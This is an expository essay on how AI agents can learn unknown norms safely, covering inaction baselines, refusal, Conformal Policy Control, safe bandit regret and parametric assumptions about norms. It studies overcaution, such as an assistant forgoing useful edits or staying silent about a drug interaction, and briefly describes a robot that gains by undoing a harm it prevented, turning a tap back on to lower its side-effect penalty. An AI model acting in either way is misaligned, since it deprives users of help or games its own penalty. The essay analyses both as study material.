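Doing nothing is often fine. An assistant can leave a shared folder untidy if tidying was never its job. But if a user relies on it for medication reminders and it stays silent one evening because it is unsure whether the user has guests, it has broken a duty to act. In Safe-LUCB's notation, a duty to send at least one reminder would be $-x \le -1$, where $x$ is the number of reminders and the limit $c$ is $-1$. The zero action violates this constraint. The assumption that $c$ is positive excludes such constraints.

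Designers face a related difficulty when they penalise an AI system for side effects. The penalty needs a point of comparison, and one option is an inaction baseline, which is the world as it would have been if the system had done nothing. With this baseline, the system isn't penalised for changes that would have happened anyway. However, it also isn't penalised for failing to prevent a harm, and it may be penalised for preventing one. If a household robot turns off a tap that someone left running, the world differs from the baseline, in which the kitchen floods, so the robot could reduce its penalty by turning the tap back on.

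Comparing an action with doing nothing *from now on* removes this incentive, because once the tap is off, doing nothing leaves it off. But "doing nothing" is still ambiguous. For a car on a bend, it could mean holding the wheel still, taking the foot off the pedal or braking, and the car would end up in a different place each time.

Unlike when an agent simply does nothing, the other person knows about a refusal and can go elsewhere. If a user asks an agent to read a colleague's private messages, refusing is safe. Refusing is much less safe when the person has nowhere else to go, as when an agent answers a building's emergency line and the caller is trapped in the lift. A refusal can also reveal private information. Suppose a manager asks an agent whether an employee is off sick. If the agent answers when the answer is no but declines to comment when it is yes, declining tells the manager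 that the employee is sick. Refusals that are each acceptable can also form an unacceptable pattern, for instance if the agent turns down people with unfamiliar names more often because it is less sure about them.

When an agent becomes unsure during a task, whether it can safely stop depends on what it has just done. Stopping works well if the agent has written an email and not yet sent it, but badly if it has withdrawn money from one account and not yet paid it into another, or deleted the old version of a document before saving the new one. Good design can help, because an agent that saves the new version before deleting the old one can stop at any point without losing the document.

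Whether stopping is safe can also depend on what others do. If one driverless car stops because it cannot interpret the junction ahead, traffic can usually get round it. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city and a whole fleet stops for the same reason, the cars may block buses and ambulances. Testing a single car would not reveal this problem. The slack of a default action can shrink as more copies of the same system use it at once.

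The last candidate is to copy a policy that people already trust. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. An agent that takes over a clerk's correspondence could answer each letter as the clerk would have. Copying handles duties and half-finished work better than any single action does, because the clerk sent reminders when they were due and didn't stop in the middle of a payment. But some permissions belong to particular people. A doctor's secretary may open patients' records, and a friend may tease someone about a divorce. An agent that copied either might cause serious offence. The clerk may also have ignored some rules, or never have faced the agent's current situation.

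### Moving away from a trusted policy

An agent that only copies will never do better than whoever it copies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformal Policy Control* how it can move towards a policy expected to earn more reward while keeping average harm below a level the user chooses. Conformal methods are statistical methods that use held-out data to set a threshold, with a guarantee that holds even with a limited number of observations.

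The method starts from a safe policy, a new policy trained for reward, and a risk tolerance $\alpha$. The safe policy's expected loss must be at most $\alpha$. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know how people will react to its actions, but it must know how likely each policy is to choose each action.

Suppose an agent answers complaints for a shop. It can forward a complaint to a person, offer a voucher or pay a refund. The safe policy forwards 80 per cent of complaints, offers a voucher for 15 per cent and pays a refund for 5 per cent. For the new policy, the figures are 10, 30 and 60 per cent. A violation is a reply that the shop's owner objects to, and the owner tolerates violations in up to 10 per cent of replies.

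The first step is to limit how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. For each action $a$ in situation $x$, the agent takes the smaller of two numbers, the new policy's probability and $\beta$ times the safe policy's probability, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\big)$$

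With $\beta = 2$, the three numbers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 20, 60 and 20 per cent. A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Next, the agent needs to choose $\beta$ from data that the safe policy produced. Suppose the shop has 1,000 old cases that the agent did not use in training. The safe policy forwarded 800 complaints, offered 150 vouchers and paid 50 refunds, and the owner objected to 6 of the vouchers and 10 of the refunds. To predict how a candidate policy would do, the agent gives each case a weight $w_i$, which says how many times as likely the candidate is to give that reply. With $\beta = 2$, every voucher and refund counts four times, and every forwarded complaint counts a quarter. The agent also adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss $B$ and the largest weight, to allow for the next customer. The candidate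 passes if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss in case $i$. For $\beta = 2$ the left side is (16 × 4 + 4)/1,004, or 6.8 per cent.

| Limit β | Forward | Voucher | Refund | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 4.7 | 16% | 47% | 37% | 10.0% |
| 12 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 14.2% |

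The agent starts with the smallest $\beta$ and increases it until a candidate fails, which here happens just above 4.7. It could instead have estimated the risk of every candidate and picked the largest $\beta$ that looked safe, but Prinster and colleagues warn that this favours candidates whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

Finally, the agent can follow the limited policy by rejection sampling, which means drawing a reply from the new policy and sometimes discarding it and drawing again. With $\beta = 4.7$, it would keep every forwarded complaint and every voucher, but only about 39 per cent of the refunds. This requires no retraining, and if the owner later tolerates less, the agent only has to choose a new $\beta$.

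The theorem bounds the expected loss of the next action by

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change, in relative terms, if a different case had been in the calibration data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 0.118, slightly more than the owner asked for. After several rounds of improvement, the exact weights take too long to compute. Prinster and colleagues then use an approximation, which the theorem does not cover.

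### What the experiments tested

In one experiment, a learner selected training records for a prediction model from data on robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time. An artificial rule marked some records as off limits, and the target violation rate was 20 per cent. The policy with this limit kept violations at the target while the prediction error fell, and in some cases the final error was lower than without the limit.

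Another experiment imitated protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed improvements to sequences of 32 symbols. Some sequences were infeasible, just as a cell cannot produce certain proteins. Conformal Policy Control limited the share of infeasible proposals, which soon rose above 80 per cent without it. With tolerances above 0.6, it also helped the search find slightly better sequences, probably because the search wasted fewer tests.

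Prinster and colleagues also compared their method with a standard method for finding the best point on a two-dimensional surface with forbidden regions. At a tolerance of 0.4, the standard method broke the constraint too often at all three settings they tried. The version with the limit stayed well below 0.4 and earned about as much reward or more. Their experiment on medical questions, which sounds closest to an AI assistant, tests a related method for filtering false claims out of answers and does not involve policy control.

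These results are encouraging for problems where a failure wastes one test. Tolerances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent are far higher than people would accept for most norms, and no experiment measured anyone's objections. Smaller tolerances need more data. Because of the imaginary violation, the agent needs at least 999 old cases with no real violations before it can confirm even the safe policy at $\alpha = 0.001$.

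The guarantee is also an average over situations, as Prinster and colleagues say. The shop's 10 per cent could mean that every customer runs a small risk of an objectionable reply, or that one customer in ten, perhaps everyone who writes in a foreign language, always gets one. Prinster and colleagues describe the guarantee as suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population and less informative about a particular action. It also depends on the mix of situations staying the same. If the shop starts selling medicines, the old cases will not represent the new customers.

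The method still requires a safe policy to start from. Prinster and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because any existing policy will do if its risk is at most $\alpha$, and a user who knows little can choose a loose $\alpha$. That is reasonable, but as with Khezeli and Bitar's constructed baseline, the learner can know less only because the guarantee is weaker. For a norm that the agent must almost never break, someone needs good evidence that the starting policy almost never breaks it.

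### One action or a policy?

A linear bandit can start from a single default action, because its assumptions let it draw conclusions about similar actions. Conformal Policy Control makes no such assumptions, so it needs a safe policy that already takes every action occasionally. If the safe policy always forwarded complaints, the limit on vouchers and refunds would be $\beta$ times zero, and the agent would never offer either.

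A single safe action is also too rigid for an agent that acts among people. Pacchiano and colleagues require their safe action to be available in every round and to have the same cost each time. Silence meets these conditions for the tenant. It may also meet them for an agent that only drafts text for a user to review, since the user can always write the text without the agent. But when other people depend on what an agent does, the cost of doing nothing, refusing or stopping changes with the situation. Such an agent needs a policy instead of a single action. The policy might be to leave things alone in general, but to finish or undo a payment the agent has begun, call for help if someone is in danger, and ask a person when one is available.

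This makes the assumption much stronger. Knowing that silence is safe for the tenant takes one fact about her building, but knowing that such a policy is safe requires already knowing which duties the agent has, which operations it must not leave unfinished and whom it may ask. An agent can get much of this from a language model's general knowledge or from records of how people did the job. These sources provide evidence that the policy is safe, whereas the theorems assume it is. If the evidence is wrong, the agent can break a norm on its first step.

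Safe exploration is a more plausible way to learn the finer points of a norm than to learn serious prohibitions and duties, because the agent's default action has to respect those from the start. The agent can require less of its default by being careful about what it starts. For example, if it doesn't know how to abandon a bank transfer safely halfway through, it can decline to start one while the money is still in the account and the user has time to pay another way.

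## What does cautious learning cost?

A cautious learner loses reward until it can prove that the best safe action is safe. The assistant that makes unrequested changes to a user's documents could make five per session without crossing the user's limit, but it starts with one. Until it reaches five, it leaves some useful work undone in each session. This loss is easy to miss because people rarely complain about corrections an assistant didn't make.

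### The regret of safety

An unknown constraint adds a second source of regret to the ordinary cost of trying things out. Amani and colleagues separate the two sources by splitting the regret in each round. If $\tilde\mu_t$ is the parameter value that made the chosen action look best, then

$$r_t = \left(\mu^\top x_t - \tilde\mu_t^\top x_t\right) + \left(\tilde\mu_t^\top x_t - \mu^\top x^*\right)$$

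The first bracket measures how over-optimistic the learner's estimate was for the action it chose, and it shrinks as data come in. The second compares that estimate with the true loss of the best safe action $x^*$. In an ordinary bandit the second bracket is never positive, because the learner could have chosen $x^*$ and picked an action that looked at least as good. In a safe bandit, $x^*$ may lie outside the certified set, so the learner may have good evidence that $x^*$ is better and still be unable to play it. Amani and colleagues call this extra loss the regret of safety.

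How long caution causes a loss depends on the slack of the best action, $\Delta = c - \mu^\top B x^*$. Suppose only the first three unrequested changes in a session help the assistant's user. The best action is then three changes, with an objection of 0.6 and a slack of 0.4. An assistant that always plays at its certified limit can certify three changes after 14 sessions, and caution no longer keeps it from the best action. But if all five changes help equally, the best action is to make all five, which leaves no slack, and the assistant never certifies it.

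Amani and colleagues prove a bound for each case. If the slack $\Delta$ is positive and the learner knows its value, a phase of random actions with length proportional to $1/\Delta^2$ brings the best action into the certified set. Halving the slack makes this phase four times as long, but its length grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. Total regret is then of order $\sqrt{T}$, as it would be without a constraint.

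If the slack is zero or unknown, the learner has to balance two sources of regret. A random phase of $T'$ rounds adds about $T'$. Afterwards, the best certified action is still worse than the best action overall by about $1/\sqrt{T'}$ per round, which adds about $T/\sqrt{T'}$ over the rest of the run. The two amounts are equal when $T' = T^{2/3}$, so regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds and constants of 1, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

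A learner that doesn't know the slack can also estimate it as it learns. Amani and colleagues describe a variant that calculates a lower bound on the slack during the random phase and ends the phase once it has lasted as long as that bound requires. The variant had lower regret in their simulations, but they don't separately prove that it does better.

### What restores the faster rate

Amani and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can improve on $T^{2/3}$ regret in their setting. Later algorithms achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret even when the best action lies on the limit, but they receive more feedback.

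| Result | Regret | Feedback on the limit | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues, known positive slack | $\sqrt{T}$ | Only the losses | Small actions are safe; the slack |
| Amani and colleagues, zero or unknown slack | $T^{2/3}$ | Only the losses | Small actions are safe |
| Moradipari and colleagues | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ | Noisy reading every round | The zero action is safe, with known slack |
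| Hutchinson and colleagues | $d\sqrt{T}$ | Noisy reading every round | As above; every action has smaller versions |
| Sridharan and Yoo, linear case | $d\sqrt{T}$ | Noisy reading every round | All actions up to a certain size are safe |

The rates leave out logarithmic factors, and $d$ is the number of unknown quantities in the constraint.

The readings help because they measure the constraint that limits the learner's actions. When the assistant makes four changes and gets a reading of the user's objection, it becomes less uncertain about the objection to four changes, so its safety margin shrinks. In Safe-LUCB, the loss from an action $x$ gives information about $\mu$ in the direction of $x$, but the safety of $x$ depends on $\mu$ in the direction of $Bx$. The learner may therefore learn little about the safety of its preferred actions by taking them, which is probably why it needs a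 long random phase.

$T^{2/3}$ is the best regret rate that Amani and colleagues could prove for a learner that never sees how close it is to the limit, so safe learning does not always require regret that grows this fast. Sridharan and Yoo's results also need a learner that finds out after each round what loss every available action would have produced, whereas an assistant normally sees only the result of the action it took.

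The bounds can still be large at the faster rate. The bound of Hutchinson and colleagues is inversely proportional to the limit, so it doubles if people tolerate half as much. The bound of Moradipari and colleagues includes the factor $d^{3/2}$, where $d$ is the number of unknown quantities, so with 100 of them the factor is 1,000.

### The last half a change

The assistant's certified limit depends on the sum of squares, which adds up the squared number of changes over all sessions. With a true $a$ of 0.2 and a confidence radius of 1 divided by the square root of that sum, certifying $x$ changes takes a sum of

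$$\left(\frac{5x}{5-x}\right)^2$$

Suppose the assistant now plays at its certified limit in every session, and ignore the fact that real changes come in whole numbers.

| Certified limit | Sum of squares needed | Sessions so far | Useful changes forgone so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | about 40 | about 77 |
| 4.5 | 2,025 | about 127 | about 135 |
| 4.9 | 60,025 | about 2,610 | about 550 |

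Between 4.5 and 4.9 changes, each session adds only 20 to 24 to the sum of squares, which has to grow by 58,000. This takes about 2,480 sessions, so the assistant spends 95 per cent of its time gaining the last 0.4 of a change.

The example also shows that the total shortfall can grow like $\sqrt{T}$ when the best action lies on the limit. After $t$ sessions, the assistant falls short of five changes by roughly $5/\sqrt{t}$, and these shortfalls add up to about $10\sqrt{t}$.

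A user who worked with the assistant five times a day, 250 days a year, would provide 1,250 sessions a year. The assistant would certify four changes in eight working days and 4.9 in about two years. But this example uses an optimistic confidence radius. If $\beta_t$ stayed at 5, as in the earlier calculation, the assistant would need about 25 times as many sessions. It would take nine months to certify four changes, two and a half years for 4.5 and 52 years for 4.9. In the first year it would leave out about 2,060 of the 6,250 changes that the user would have accepted.

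Few users provide this much information about a single habit. In the MovieLens dataset, which researchers often use to test recommendation systems, 943 people gave about 100,000 film ratings, or roughly 106 each. An assistant also has many habits to learn about, and most sessions will provide no information about most of them.

### Learning from other users

Sharing data is the obvious remedy. If 1,000 colleagues work under the same norm about unrequested changes, they need only 13 working days to supply the 65,000 sessions required for 4.9 changes.

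When each user's preference is private, data from other people can still show what users are usually like. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) tested this with film recommendations in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from at least one decision known to be safe and works outwards. In this experiment, it had to avoid films that a viewer would rate below the average of all ratings. The researchers described each film, and each viewer in a training group, by 20 numbers. SafeOpt used the distribution of the viewers' numbers as its starting estimate for a new viewer, then updated that estimate with the new viewer's own ratings.

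One new viewer's only known favourite was *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the viewer had rated above the threshold. An ordinary bandit algorithm with the same starting assumptions suggested a film rated below the threshold on its fourth try, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. In runs of 300 rounds, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe suggestion. The test was fairly easy, though, because the algorithms could suggest only films that the viewer had already rated, and people seldom watch films they expect to hate.

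Starting beliefs of this kind change what a guarantee means. Suppose that for 99 users in 100 the assistant's $a$ is at most 0.4. If it assumes the same of a new user, it can make two changes in the first session instead of one. But for the remaining user, two changes may be too many, and more data about everyone else won't help. The 1 per cent risk falls on the same sensitive people each time, rather than on anyone who happens to get noisy readings. These people may have something in common, such as working on legal documents where every date matters.

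This kind of pooling is therefore reasonable when new users resemble earlier ones and an occasional mistake does little harm. It can mislead if people who disliked unrequested changes stopped using the assistant, because the data will then overstate how tolerant new users are. For serious preferences, it seems better to use other people's data to decide what to try next and the user's own reactions to decide what is safe.

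### Saving up for experiments

Caution costs much less if the learner can make up for a bad round with good ones. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10 per cent behind what its current site would have earned. If the current site, the default, earns $\mu_0$ per round on average and the company accepts a fractional loss of $\alpha$, then after every round $t$ the requirement is

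$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t \;\ge\; t\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0$$

where $m_s$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $s$. The difference between the two sides is a budget. With $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each round with the default adds 0.05 to it. An untested option that might earn nothing could reduce it by 0.45, so the company can try that option after nine rounds with the default.

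The Conservative UCB algorithm picks the option that looks best on an optimistic estimate. It then uses a pessimistic estimate to check whether trying that option could push the budget below zero, and if so, it plays the default for that round. A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays only the default until the budget can cover all the losses that an ordinary bandit algorithm might make later.

BudgetFirst pays for its long wait by multiplying the usual regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount. With $K$ untested options and $n$ rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two amounts are

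$$\frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{\alpha\mu_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{Kn} + \frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

With four options, a million rounds and the numbers above, BudgetFirst's regret is 40,000 and Conservative UCB's is 2,080. Without any constraint, the regret would be 2,000.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the additional regret. For any algorithm that satisfies the constraint on average, some set of rewards makes its regret at least about $K/(51.5\,\alpha\mu_0)$ or $\sqrt{Kn}/7.2$, whichever is larger, if the run is long enough. This bound matches the regret of Conservative UCB up to constants and a logarithmic factor. It holds even if the learner only has to meet the requirement in the last round, so requiring it in every round does not worsen the best possible rate. In their simulations, however, an algorithm that could violate the requirement early did noticeably better,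 because it could experiment from the start.

The algorithm can learn the default's average reward instead of being given it, and the regret stays of the same order. If rewards can follow any pattern, the penalty rises to about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, or 1,600 in the example instead of 80, and Wu and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm could reduce it. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to choices that depend on context, such as personalised advertisements.

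This constraint is better suited to an agent's performance than to its compliance with norms. A shop owner might well let an agent test new replies to customers as long as sales never fall more than 10 per cent behind. But good sales would not compensate a customer whose address the agent published.

### Safe actions that caution never reaches

So far, the cautious learner has been slow but has kept improving. It can also get permanently stuck. In SafeOpt, one unknown function $f$ measures how good each decision is, and a decision is safe if its value is at least $h$. The learner knows that the value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If it knows the value at $x$ to within $\varepsilon$, it can certify $x'$ when

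$$f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two decisions. Newly certified decisions may allow it to certify others, and so on until nothing new passes the test.

The tenant is choosing an hour for her trumpet practice. She scores each hour by her neighbours' goodwill, which must not fall below 0, and she knows that the score changes by at most 1 per hour. She also knows that three o'clock is safe and scores 1.5, so she can try any time up to half past four. Half past four scores 0.5, which means that any time up to five o'clock is safe too. Five o'clock scores 0, so she has to stop there. Children in the building do their homework from then until seven. Nine o'clock is the best hour of the day, with a score of 2, because everyone enjoys some music by then. But she can't work her way to it in small steps without practising during the two hours of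 homework.

Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm that learns only to within $\varepsilon$ can certify anything outside this reachable region. They therefore compare SafeOpt with the best *reachable* decision and prove that, with high probability, it finds one almost as good without ever choosing an unsafe one. This standard is sensible for an algorithm, but it leaves out what is lost when better decisions are unreachable. If three o'clock is the best hour the tenant can reach, she has no regret by this standard when she chooses it, although she loses half a point of goodwill every day. In Sui and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm with no safety rule had negative regret by this standard, because it could cross the gaps to better decisions.

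Even within the reachable region, a learner can get stuck if it pursues only reward. Sui and colleagues tested a variant that always chose the certified decision with the highest optimistic estimate. It sometimes skipped poor decisions near the edge of the certified set, even though measuring them would have opened up better ones beyond. From the decisions that might be best and those that might expand the set, SafeOpt measures the one whose value is most uncertain. A cautious learner therefore spends some of its time on actions that are useful mainly for what they reveal about the limit.

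Sridharan and Yoo turn this relationship between reward and information into a measure of how hard a safe learning problem is. In each round, their learner works out what it would like to do if it could use every action that *might* be safe, and then falls back on actions that are certainly safe. Without context, their measure is

$$V_\kappa = \max_y\left\{\mathbb{E}[\ell(a,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde a,y)]\right\} - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(a)]$$

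Here $\tilde a$ is the action the learner would like to take, $a$ is the certified action it takes instead, and $\ell(a,y)$ is the loss from $a$ if the outcome is $y$. The quantity $\Delta(a)$ is the largest disagreement about $a$ among the constraints that the learner still considers plausible. The part in braces is the loss from taking $a$ instead of $\tilde a$, and the learner subtracts from it $\kappa$ times the amount it could still learn from $a$. If $V_\kappa$ is zero or less for a moderate $\kappa$, every loss from caution comes with enough information to justify it. Because the total amount the learner can learn is limited, the total loss from caution is also limited.

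The assistant's problem passes this test. When its certified limit is 4, it still considers values of $a$ from 0.15 to 0.25 plausible, so up to 6.7 changes might be safe. Falling back from 6.7 to 4 gives up 2.7 changes, while the plausible objections to four changes range from 0.6 to 1. The loss is about 6.7 times the width of that range. At a certified limit of 4.5, the ratio is about 5.6. The assistant loses something in each session, but it also learns something every time.

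If the assistant knew only that making *no* unrequested changes was safe, it would fail the test. The predicted objection to zero changes is zero for every possible $a$, so the assistant would learn nothing from a thousand such sessions and would forgo 5,000 useful changes. Sridharan and Yoo give the general form of this example, in which the constraint is linear and only the zero action is known to be safe.

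They also prove that no algorithm can escape such a trap in a simplified setting with fixed losses. If the long-run average of $V_\kappa$ stays above zero no matter how the learner falls back, there is a set of safe actions that the learner cannot expand, even if it knows each action's constraint value exactly. Every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the regret after a million rounds is at least 100,000.

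The learner gets trapped because it is never allowed to take a chance. Sridharan and Yoo show that if it only has to keep the *sum* of its constraint values small, it can play actions that might be safe and learn from the results. The tenant would learn more from practising once at six o'clock and annoying her neighbours, or from one neighbour telling her that nine is fine, than from years of careful practice at three.

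### Too careful, or not careful enough?

Regret measures only the reward that a learner forgoes, so low regret doesn't show that its caution was worthwhile. That depends on how much harm a violation would have done. Caution can also improve results, as moderate limits on risk sometimes did in the experiments on Conformal Policy Control.

Suppose each useful change saves the user a minute. With the more realistic confidence radius, a tolerant user loses about 34 hours to the assistant's caution in its first year. If a violation means spending two minutes undoing edits, most people would probably prefer an assistant that tries five changes and backs off when they object. If a violation means losing the only copy of a contract, the caution is worth the 34 hours.

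Suppose a company has many users, and nine in ten would accept five changes while the tenth would accept only one. Dropping the caution is then a net gain as long as the harm to the tenth user is equivalent to less than about 310 hours. But this calculation treats convenience for nine people as compensation for harm to another, which many norms rule out. The same problem arises when an assistant's user gains the time and a colleague loses the drafts. Users can reasonably choose how much risk to take with their own preferences, as the company in *Conservative Bandits* chooses $\alpha$, but they have less right to choose it for others.

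It also matters whether someone can repair the loss. A user can ask for a fourth date to be corrected, but nobody can make a colleague forget a private message. Caution does the most damage when the person affected doesn't know anything is missing, for example when an assistant doesn't mention a possible drug interaction because it is unsure whether the user wants to discuss health.

Most of the benefit of leaving the default comes early, so an agent can stop expanding before it reaches the limit. In the version of the example with the smaller confidence radius, the assistant could stop at 4.5 changes, after 127 sessions. Over the next 2,480 sessions, the user would get about 820 fewer changes than if the assistant had continued towards 4.9, or about one fewer every three sessions. But the user's sensitivity could then rise by a tenth before the assistant crossed the limit.

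## What must be assumed about the shape of a norm?

The assistant that makes unrequested changes to a user's documents can certify four changes in a session without ever having made more than one, because it assumes that the user's objection to $x$ changes is $a \cdot x$. Each reading at one change helps it estimate $a$, and therefore the objection to two, three or four changes. This assumption is parametric, meaning that the constraint has a known form with a limited number of unknowns, here only $a$.

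Such an assumption saves a lot of trial and error. Suppose the tenant can play for up to 60 minutes with the open horn and up to 60 with the mute, in whole minutes, which gives 3,721 possible programmes. If each open minute adds a fixed amount of disturbance and each muted minute adds another fixed amount, she could work out which programmes are safe from two exact measurements. If the programmes' disturbance levels are unrelated, she can learn about each one only by playing it.

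The form does not have to be a straight line. In the work of Sridharan and Yoo, the learner starts with a class of possible constraints and rules out those that fit the data badly. How much it learns about untried actions depends on the class, and they measure this with a quantity called the eluder dimension. At precision $\epsilon$, a new action depends on earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ if any two functions in the class that satisfy

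$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \left(f(a_i) - f'(a_i)\right)^2} \le \epsilon$$

also differ by at most $\epsilon$ at the new action. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on the ones before it, at some precision coarser than $\epsilon$. Roughly, it counts how often a new action can still surprise someone who knows the class. For a linear constraint with $d$ unknown numbers it is of order $d \log(1/\epsilon)$, and for a list of $N$ candidate functions it is at most $N - 1$. For $K$ unrelated actions it is $K$, because each one can be a surprise.

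In Sridharan and Yoo's regret bound, the regret from learning the constraint grows roughly with the square root of the eluder dimension. A designer who is unsure of the constraint's form can therefore choose a richer class and accept some loss of reward. But a low eluder dimension does not guarantee that the learner can make progress, because it may not be allowed to try the informative actions.

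### A jump that the readings do not show

Suppose the user hardly minds one or two unrequested changes but sees three as taking over the document. The objection is still 0.2 per change for one or two changes, but it is 1.5 for three or more. The limit is still 1, and the assistant still assumes that the objection is proportional to the number of changes.

After 57 sessions with one change each, the confidence radius is $1/\sqrt{57}$, or about 0.132. The largest plausible $a$ is then 0.332, so the certified limit is just above 3. The assistant makes three changes, which exceeds the actual limit by half.

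Every reading up to then was accurate and matched what a tolerant user would have produced. The failure probability δ does not cover this case. Further sessions with one change would not have helped, because they would only have raised the certified limit.

It also recovers badly from the mistake. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a straight line fits, so least squares treats the reading of 1.5 as one more point on the line. This raises the estimate of $a$ to 0.24 and lowers the certified limit to 2.7, so the assistant goes back to two changes. These produce mild readings, the estimate falls, and after seven sessions the assistant certifies three again. In the long run it breaks the limit in about one session in four, because the estimate settles at the value where three changes look just acceptable.

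The designer could allow for a jump at an unknown number of changes. The constraint would still be simple, with only two unknown numbers, $a$ and the place of the jump. But sessions with one change look the same wherever the jump is, so the assistant could never certify that two changes are safe. Sridharan and Yoo describe this trap.

A smoothness assumption, such as SafeOpt's limit $L$ on how fast the constraint can change, has the same problem. The user's objection rises from 0.4 at two changes to 1.5 at three, so $L$ must be at least 1.1. With that value, the assistant must allow for an objection of 1.3 at two changes, so it stays at one, although the user would accept two. With $L = 0.2$, it would certify five changes as safe. The assistant can't tell from sessions with one change which value is right.

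### Arbitrary rules

A linear constraint also requires someone to list the features of an action that people object to. The tenant's list has two features, open minutes and muted minutes. If her neighbours all support one football club and she practises the song of its rival, data about minutes will not explain their reaction.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule like this a silly rule, meaning that following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Dress codes and the Awá preference for dark feathers are examples. Speed limits, by contrast, are important rules, because other people are less likely to be hurt when drivers obey them. People can still care about a silly rule, as the Awá do in associating bright feathers with spirits and ancestors.

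They also give a reason to expect many such rules. In their simulations, each member of a group of 100 decides whether to stay based on how many others seem willing to punish violations. Silly rules give members more chances to observe this willingness. When upholding the rules was a small burden, groups with many silly rules survived unfounded doubts about enforcement better, and broke up faster when there were too few punishers. When the burden was larger, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed first. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to learning agents and calls such rules ubiquitous. These results come from models, not surveys of real communities, but if they are roughly right, a safe learner cannot treat arbitrary rules as rare exceptions.

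A learner cannot work out the form of a silly rule from its purpose, because it has none. Someone who knows that loud music keeps children awake can guess that drilling does too, but they cannot deduce from a rule that arrows must have dark feathers whether the shaft may be painted.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents built on language models can learn rules of this kind. A newcomer discussed exam questions with two other agents, which shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise it got "No response." The 48 norms included using a certain symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs, and replacing "therefore" with the invented word "plok". Newcomers given only a record of recent discussions mostly failed, even when they ran on a frontier model. They did much better with a separate component that edited their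 messages to fit the norm. Wynn and colleagues argue that such a component needs a "structural prior", a built-in assumption about the form that compliance takes.

The form of the norm made a large difference:

| Form of the norm | Share of messages that followed it |
|---|---|
| Insert a symbol or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Use a word at least so many times | 42% |
| Replace a word with an invented one | 30% |
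| Use a word exactly so many times | 17% |

The differences between norms of the same form are more surprising. In one configuration, the agent followed the rule "begin with *gramblix*" in 62 per cent of messages and the rule "begin with *zorbax*" in 1.6 per cent, though a bandit designer would write both rules with the same formula. An agent that generalises this unevenly has no parametric assumption that anyone could state, so its success with one norm is poor evidence of how it will do with the next.

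The agents also had trouble telling which features mattered. When the other two agents had personal habits that nobody enforced, newcomers copied the habits along with the norm. In one case the norm was a single symbol, but the agent's description of it also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Copying too much can also make newcomers follow the actual norm less often, though it may look like the cautious mistake. This happened when Wynn and colleagues capped messages at 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet.

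These norms mostly require agents to add something, so the experiment measures something different from staying within a limit, and a newcomer who makes a mistake loses only some help. Still, it is direct evidence about the form agents assume a norm takes, and it suggests that current agents do not start with a dependable assumption.

### Rules with exceptions

Other norms have a clear purpose and no fixed threshold. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) mentions a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles and may no longer matter once the emergency is over. The paper proposes that an AI system treat a rule as the stored result of working out what the people affected would agree to, and redo that reasoning when circumstances change. This would help with the road sign but seems less useful for dark feathers, where there is little to reason from.

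Exceptions can greatly increase how many numbers the learner has to estimate. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation could affect whether an action is acceptable. If their effects simply add up, there are 20 unknown numbers. If each pair of facts can also have an effect of its own, there are another 190. If any combination can matter, there are 1,048,576 in total. The robot with the boxes already needs effects for combinations of more than two facts, because urgent medical equipment excuses breaking an ordinary vase but not a sacred one.

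For safety, a designer can leave out exceptions that loosen a norm but has to find those that make it stricter. A driver who does not know that the emergency is over loses time by taking a longer route but does no harm. An assistant may do serious damage by correcting one date in a document if it does not know that a court will compare two versions word for word, though the user would have welcomed the same correction in any other file.

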